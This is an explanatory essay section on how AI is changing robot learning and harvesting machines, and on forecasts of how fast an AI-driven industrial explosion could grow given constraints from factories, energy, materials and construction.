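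1. A person controls the robot remotely and performs a task, such as folding a shirt, many times. This is called teleoperation.
2. A computer records what the robot's cameras see and how its joints move.
3. Engineers train a model to predict the person's next movements from the camera images.
4. The robot then carries out the movements that the model predicts, and the model updates its predictions as the scene changes.

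The best-known models of this kind include π0 from the startup Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, and Helix from the humanoid maker Figure. Their developers start with a model already trained on text and images from the internet, so it can recognize a shirt before it learns to fold one. They then train it on the robot demonstrations. Part of the system interprets the scene and the instructions, and a faster part controls the motion.

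Robots can also practice in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies try a task at once without breaking anything. This works well for walking but less well for handling objects, because simulators do not accurately reproduce how soft things bend or how surfaces grip each other. A robot that has learned to fold a shirt in simulation may therefore fail with a real one.

Researchers have begun to use these methods on fruit. *Learning to Pick* (2025) trained a robot arm to pick clustered strawberries from demonstrations by a remote operator. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) tested four standard learning methods on a mock tree with artificial fruit. The methods reached the right fruit in 76% to 84% of attempts but never picked it. A version designed for harvesting, which is told which fruit to pick and where to grasp it, succeeded 88% of the time but took 21.5 seconds per fruit.

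The test used only four arrangements of fruit, and larger commercial models might do better. But it suggests that general methods for training robots still need a lot of adaptation before they are useful on a farm.

### The Humanoid Olympic Games

In 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who had spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of household tasks that he thought robots could not yet do. They included using a key, turning a sock the right way out and washing a greasy pan. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing most of the tasks on the list with ordinary cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. Holson then published a harder set, which robots have not yet completed.

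The videos show what the robots can do at their best. Physical Intelligence also reported that its robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts, averaged across the tasks. At that rate, a robot would complete three such chores in a row about one time in eight.

How much a robot's failure rate matters depends on the consequences of each failure. An apple-picking robot that misses an apple can try again or leave it for the clean-up crew. A household robot that fails half the time needs someone to watch it, and that person could probably do the chore faster alone.

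### How many robots are doing paid work?

Most working robots do repetitive jobs in places that people have arranged for them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Most are arms that weld, paint or move parts in factories. They are stronger and more precise than people, but engineers usually have to plan each motion in advance. Setting up an arm can cost several times as much as the arm itself.

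Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, but people still do much of the picking and packing. Unlike the early Kiva models, some of the newer robots can steer around workers.

Waymo's driverless taxis have traveled hundreds of millions of kilometers, so they are past the demonstration stage. But the company has to map each new city and adapt its software before opening there, which slows its expansion. Driving also doesn't require manipulating objects, because the car only has to avoid hitting them.

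Humanoid robots get more attention but do much less work. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and centers that collect training data, so shipments are a poor measure of how many were put to work. Figure's humanoids worked at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months. They ran for about 1,250 hours in total, less than one full-time employee would have worked in that time.

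### Do robots need a sense of touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn human-like dexterity, because they have almost no sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which detect pressure, vibration and slipping. Most robot training data consists of images and movements, so it leaves out what a person's fingers would feel during the task. Brooks thinks more of the same data will not solve this problem.

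Fruit pickers rely on touch too. According to the Bend Bulletin's *A helping (robotic) hand for harvest* (2024), engineer Joe Davidson learned to pick apples before he built a robot hand, and he found pickers' patterns and sense of touch "very difficult" to copy in a machine.

One reply is that most jobs don't need human-like hands. People who have lost their hands can farm and weld with simple metal hooks, which give them almost no sense of touch. A robot with a screwdriver or welding torch fixed to its arm doesn't need fingers to hold the tool. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of Holson's tasks with grippers much simpler than a hand.

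The farm robots support this reply. Zhu and colleagues' apple picker uses air pressure to detect whether it is holding an apple, and the blueberry gripper uses the electric current in its motors to estimate how hard it is pulling. These are very crude substitutes for touch, but each provides the one piece of information the machine needs.

Still, the reply shows only that a task is possible without touch, not that a robot could do it cheaply. People with hooks have human brains and years of practice. In one experiment that Brooks cites, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. If a worker costs $24 an hour, a robot that takes four times as long has to cost less than $6 an hour to be worth using.

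Brooks is probably right about human-like dexterity, at least for the current generation of humanoids. That would mainly protect jobs that combine delicate handling with constant variety, such as assembling bundles of wire for cars. Machines can cut the cables and attach connectors, but people still do most of the arranging, because cables bend unpredictably and almost every design is different.

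### Has progress sped up?

Robots can now do most of the work in repetitive welding, moving goods around a warehouse, milking cows, steering tractors and driving taxis in mapped cities. They cannot yet reliably pick fresh fruit in an ordinary field, do a full range of household chores or repair things in cramped and unfamiliar places. The remaining tasks mostly require a robot to handle objects that vary, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

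AI seems to have sped up progress on these tasks in the laboratory. Within a few months, robots went from failing at most of the tasks on Holson's first list to succeeding about half the time, and a single training method worked for very different chores. Ten years earlier, engineers would probably have needed a separate research project for each.

Harvesting robots have made no such jump. If the 33-second average from the 2014 review is a fair starting point, apple-picking arms became about 14% faster each year until 2025. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) reports 8.3 seconds per attempt, which suggests that the arms built by Zhu's team became only 10% faster in the final year. That gain came mainly from smoother arm movements rather than better AI.

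The team's success rate at picking apples rose from 52% in a 2022 paper to about 80% in the 2024 season, then stayed there. The flat rate understates the latest improvement, because the 2024 figure counted an apple as a success even if the robot needed several tries. The newer robot used general-purpose vision models and no longer had the old one's camera problems in bright sunlight, but leaves could still block its suction cup.

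Harvesting robots may also improve slowly because researchers can test them in an orchard for only a few months a year. Engineers at Oregon State University have partly solved this by building an artificial branch with a fake apple attached by a magnet, so they can test their robot hand all year.

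## Could AI quickly build the machines that physical work needs?

If AI could do all the work of engineers and control robots as well as people control their own bodies, a shortage of robots would probably hold back very fast growth for years rather than decades. Factories already make most of the necessary parts, and robots could help make more robots. The history of farm mechanization mostly supports this argument for factory work, but supports it less for field work and repairs, where machines have to cope with conditions their designers did not foresee.

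### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, divides an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots, into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. They wear cameras and microphones, and the AI tells them how to do each job better. Physical output rises about tenfold.
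2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. At first, the number of robots doubles in about a year.
3. Microscopic machines take over much of the building, which Forethought calls the nanotechnology stage. Doubling then takes only days or weeks.

Using AI to direct workers requires no new hardware, so this stage could begin soonest. Forethought gets the tenfold gain by multiplying three estimates: AI would make each worker twice as productive, make organizations three times as productive, and free enough office workers to double the number of manual workers. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds down.

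The estimate for organizations looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, uses US data in which a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of such gaps. If better organization therefore raises output by 17% instead of tripling it, the total gain is less than fivefold.

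Even that gain would require more machines and materials. In the three-input economy from earlier sections, with free cognition and σ at 0.5, quadrupling effective manual labor raises output only from 1.5 to 2.4 until businesses build more capital.

AI instructions could help farm workers more when they don't know what to do next than when they lack stamina or practice. With expert advice, a beginner who is good with their hands might be able to fix many of the broken tractors that now wait for a trained mechanic. But the man who beat the suction machine in 1924 could pick four times as much cotton as an average worker, and instructions through an earpiece could not have brought the others up to his pace.

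### How quickly could robots double?

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought expects robots that can do all physical work to multiply much faster, and estimates the speed in two ways.

One method compares factories' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought writes "billion" for both figures, apparently by mistake.) At that rate, they could have replaced their buildings and equipment in about two years if they had made nothing else. Forethought thinks that working around the clock under better management could reduce this to a year or less.

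The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the extra robots would need new factories, which nobody could build in a few weeks at a normal cost. After allowing for this, and for AI replacing the engineers whose pay is part of a robot's price, Forethought again estimates about a year.

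The payback method is less convincing because it uses today's wages, and millions of robots competing for the same jobs would each earn less. Forethought gives this method less weight and says in its appendix that the first doublings might take "a few years".

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought guesses that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three, the first nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take a little over five years. But in the slowest farm sectors Forethought cites, costs halved only after ten doublings. At that pace, the same growth in robots would take nine years.

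The nanotechnology stage is much more speculative. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly. But these animals only make more of themselves, and nobody knows how to build microscopic machines that could make a power station.

### How fast could an automated economy grow?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from the whole economy instead of a single robot. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Binder uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to forecast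 how much steel America would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

A single industry that makes everything, including its own machines, shows how the calculation works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials, wears out *d* dollars of equipment, and requires *b* dollars of equipment in place. If the owners reinvest everything that is left, the growth rate is

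g = (1 − a − d)/b

With a = 0.4, d = 0.1 and b = 1, g is 0.5 a year and output doubles in about 1.4 years. Binder makes the same calculation for 398 industries together, with robots and computers in place of workers. The table shows how the doubling time changes as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds more realistic costs and delays.

| Each row adds to the one above | Years to double, current working hours | Years to double, factories running around the clock |
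|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

These rates require no new technology beyond the robots and AI that replace workers. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, and because extra factories would be of little use without extra workers.

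The present economy also makes the wrong mix of goods for such growth. Machinery is about 1% of US output but would be 17% of an economy that expanded as fast as possible. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*'s model of the changeover, energy production is the slowest essential industry to expand. It takes about four years to double and a little over two more to double again. If construction delays average a year and the economy saves 30% of its output, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

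Binder thinks redesigned factories could grow faster still, doubling in four to eight months. They could do without offices and driver's cabs, and some could return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed more workers but used less equipment per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robot labor were cheap.

The tables are less informative about industries that are small but hard to expand. One reader of the series objected that it might be impossible to double advanced chip factories every year, however much people spent. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the necessary capital to be the bottleneck, but acknowledged that he had not studied them in detail. The objection seems strong, because an input can account for a small share of total cost and still limit production.

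### Which jobs would robots have to do?

All these growth rates assume that robots can do the work, so Binder also examines what the work would be:

1. He replaces human labor in the input-output tables with robots and computers, and finds the mix of industries that a self-expanding economy would need.
2. He counts the occupations that those industries employ today.
3. Using a US government database, he breaks each occupation into activities and weights each activity by the number of people who do it.
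4. He sorts the activities by what a machine would need in order to do them.

| Type of work | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Remote work, or work that is no longer necessary | More than half |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% |
| Inspecting things and reading instruments | 8% |
| Work that needs movement and dexterity | 33% |

About half of the dexterous work is in factories, 32% is outdoors (about 11% of all tasks) and 18% is maintenance and repair (about 6% of all tasks).

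This economy has few waiters, babysitters or fruit pickers, because it mostly makes things that help it expand. An industrial explosion could therefore still happen even if robots could not pick strawberries, since people could keep picking them by hand while factories multiplied.

The shares are rough because they count how many people do an activity, not how many hours it takes, and because Binder has not checked every construction task to see whether a machine could do it. He guesses that a few percent of tasks are beyond any machine built today, even with excellent AI control. The hardest include arranging flexible cables and working by touch in places the robot cannot see.

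Such tasks would limit growth only after the economy had become much larger. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone could move to that task. The same calculation gives a limit for each group of tasks in his breakdown.

| Tasks that still need people | Share of tasks | Growth before workers run short |
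|---|---|---|
| All dexterous work | 33% | 3 times |
| Outdoor work, maintenance and repair | about 17% | 6 times |
| Maintenance and repair only | about 6% | 17 times |

Sixfold growth in ten years would be almost 20% a year. But these limits assume that workers can retrain and move to wherever the remaining jobs are. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee points out that a mine in Chile may need someone on site for the 1% of a job that a robot can't do. That worker couldn't also help at a mine in Australia, so real economies would run short of people sooner than the table implies.

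### How many robots could factories make?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but they warn against relying on this trend because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. They ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027.

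| Humanoids made per year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

Part of their evidence comes from earlier emergencies. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Even so, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

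Building new factories would cause much of the early delay. In China, a company in a hurry can build one in six to nine months, but in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an American car factory could take six to ten months. The scarcest robot parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, but they are much easier to make than computer chips.

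Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run this expansion, without help from superhuman AI or from the robots themselves, so their figures are conservative for a world that already has AGI. In Binder's model, more than 20 million robots are at work about four years after full automation.

Robots should also become cheaper. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that each doubling of production lowers the cost by 20%, as it has for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production would reduce the cost of a humanoid from about $100,000 to $10,000.

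A cheap robot would pay for itself much faster in some jobs than in others. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. If the same robot picked fruit at half a person's speed, for 60 hours a week during a 12-week harvest, it would save $10,800 a year and need almost three harvests to cover its price. A robot that could do other jobs for the rest of the year would pay for itself sooner, which is a major advantage over a machine that only picks apples.

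Manufacturing was seldom the slowest step in farm mechanization. Makers of reapers and tomato harvesters expanded production quickly once farmers wanted the machines. The long delays usually came while inventors were trying to make a machine that worked, or afterward, while labor was still cheap. Robot production could follow the same pattern.

### Would the right robots be hard to invent?

Binder expects finding suitable designs to add little to the delay, because engineers could improve the robots while factories were expanding. Farm history gives this view some support.

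One of the main obstacles for farm inventors was that they had to start again for almost every crop. General control software would help with this, because an AI that could control any arm or vehicle could apply what it learned in one job to many others. Simple hardware can also do a lot under skilled control. For example, Binder notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

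But good control can't make up for a bad machine. The suction cotton picker of 1924 had human eyes and hands guiding all four hoses, yet one man picking by hand still outperformed it. Someone would have to find out which robot bodies have similar faults.

Cheaper engineering would help most with machines that have small markets. If AI cut the cost of developing the strawberry harvester in the earlier example from $50 million to $5 million, its maker would need to recover about $68 per acre instead of $680. Many machines that are now too specialized to be worth developing could become profitable.

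Companies could also design new factories for robots from the start, as Amazon did with its warehouses. Parts could snap together instead of needing careful alignment, and robots could remove a broken part and repair it on a bench.

Older buildings and outdoor sites would be harder. Repair work resembles farm work because the robot has to deal with whatever it finds, and machines that do well in a demonstration often fail in use. The Rusts' first cotton picker did far worse in a real field than it had on a plank of cotton stalks. As a more recent example, Lee writes that six years ago he thought Starship's sidewalk delivery robots were about to spread everywhere. The company has grown since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

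Lee worries about reliability in general. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week might never pay for itself, even if it works perfectly between repairs. He expects that going from a working humanoid with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones will take 10 to 20 years. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand themselves without any human help within ten years, while Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

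Binder's estimate of several years seems reasonable for factories if AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. His case is weaker for outdoor work and repairs, but those tasks are a small enough share of work that the economy could grow several times larger while people still did them. The greater uncertainty is when AI will gain this skill. An AI that could do all office work might still lack it, and the delay would then be longer than Binder expects.

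### Delays that intelligence can and cannot shorten

Better thinking can reduce mistakes and help people do more things at once, but it does much less to speed up processes that simply take time.

| Delay | What AI could improve | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Growing seasons | Choosing which plants to breed | Waiting for each generation to grow |
| Durability tests | Predicting faults and testing many copies | Finding wear that appears only after years |
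| Construction | Planning and night work | Curing concrete and installing equipment |
| Permits | Preparing studies and applications | Decisions by officials and courts |
| Energy | Designing cheaper power sources | Building the power stations and grid |
| Materials | Finding deposits and substitutes | Opening mines and processing poorer ore |

Jack Hanna needed about twenty growing seasons to develop his machine-harvested tomato. If AI had helped him avoid three-quarters of the failures, he would still have needed about five. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder similarly assumes that AI could make most production processes three times as fast but shorten those in farming and forestry by only 20%.

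Robots are easier to test than tomatoes because a company can run thousands of them at once. Ten thousand robots working for one week would provide about 190 robot-years of experience. That should reveal most common faults, but not a seal that always cracks in its third year. Companies could accept this risk for cheap robots they expected to replace soon. They would have to be more careful with bridges or nuclear reactors.

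Construction delays would slow an industrial explosion without stopping it. In Binder's model, a two-year delay for every new structure lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. His fastest estimates assume that permits take no time, which depends on politics as much as on AI. He argues that regions with strict rules would lose business to permissive ones. That would put pressure on governments to relax their rules, but they might not do so.

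Energy is a tighter limit. At present costs, a power system built from solar panels would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An economy relying on such panels could double in about 17 months at best. Binder also describes a much lighter system that could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, but no such system exists, and it depends on a type of solar cell that nobody makes at scale.

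Materials would probably run short later. Binder expects the economy to use up most of the world's oil reserves by the time it has grown fourfold, and then need other energy sources. Copper should last longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that supplying 100 times today's energy from solar power would take 20 billion tons of copper, about three times what geologists have found or expect to find. Unless engineers found substitutes or mined poorer ore, the copper would run out after energy supply had grown roughly 30-fold, when a takeoff would already be well under way.

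### The wait for turbines in 2026

Data centers are already testing how fast physical industries can respond to AI. Many developers want gas turbines to power them, and manufacturers can't keep up:

- GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.
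- Siemens Energy had a backlog of almost 70 gigawatts, and its customers faced waits of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.
- Siemens Energy also said in November that high demand could last through 2035, as Penrod (2026) reports in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*.

Up to half of the data-center capacity planned for 2026 could be late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). A shortage of equipment is one of several obstacles for developers.

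Manufacturers are responding, but slowly. Siemens Energy plans to make 50% more transformers by 2030, or only about 10% more a year. The three largest turbine makers are expanding, and the Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the US market, as Patel (2026) describes in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. Some developers are also trying technologies they once considered too awkward, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

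Binder leaves these queues out of his growth rates because they depend on how many customers are waiting, not how long the equipment takes to make. A large transformer takes about three months to build, even if the buyer waits years for it. Leaving the queues out is reasonable for an economy that has already adjusted to fast growth, but too optimistic for the first few years of a boom, when sudden demand creates them. Manufacturers also have to decide whether the demand will last long enough to pay for a new factory.

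Construction workers could be scarce for the same reason. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build. That seems manageable, but the estimate excludes the mines, power stations and chip factories that an industrial explosion would also need. Those projects would compete with data centers for electricians, who take years to train. AI-directed work could help most here if it let beginners safely do some of an electrician's job.

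### Where the farm comparison fails

Farm machines always needed people to run them, so a farmer with one driver gained little from a tenth tractor. Horses came closer than tractors to being self-reproducing machines, but they needed people to handle them and land to feed them, which limited their numbers. Robots that could do every job would not need people to run them, though they would need energy.

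Demand also differs between farming and machine-building. Farming became a smaller part of the economy because people wanted only so much food, but an economy that makes machines can use them to make more machines, so it doesn't have to run out of customers as quickly. Someone still has to want the extra production. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary wants could support several doublings. Competition between countries might support more.

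The most important objection is that an AI engineer, unlike a tractor, could design the next machine, study its failures and improve it. AI might therefore avoid much of the delay seen in farm mechanization. Inventors tried to build a cotton picker for 77 years before John Rust thought of wetting a smooth spindle, and an AI that tested thousands of ideas might have found that solution quickly.

But finding the idea was only part of the delay. It took 21 years to get from Rust's idea in 1927 to International Harvester's commercial production in 1948, and almost 20 more for machines to pick 90% of the crop. Even if AI had eliminated the 77-year search for the idea and halved the time from idea to production, machines would still have taken about 30 years to reach that share.

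That reply is weaker for factory robots than for cotton pickers. A factory can test and run a robot all year instead of for only a few months. Low wages might still delay purchases, as they did in Mississippi, but a robot that worked three shifts could be worth buying at wages too low to justify a cotton picker.
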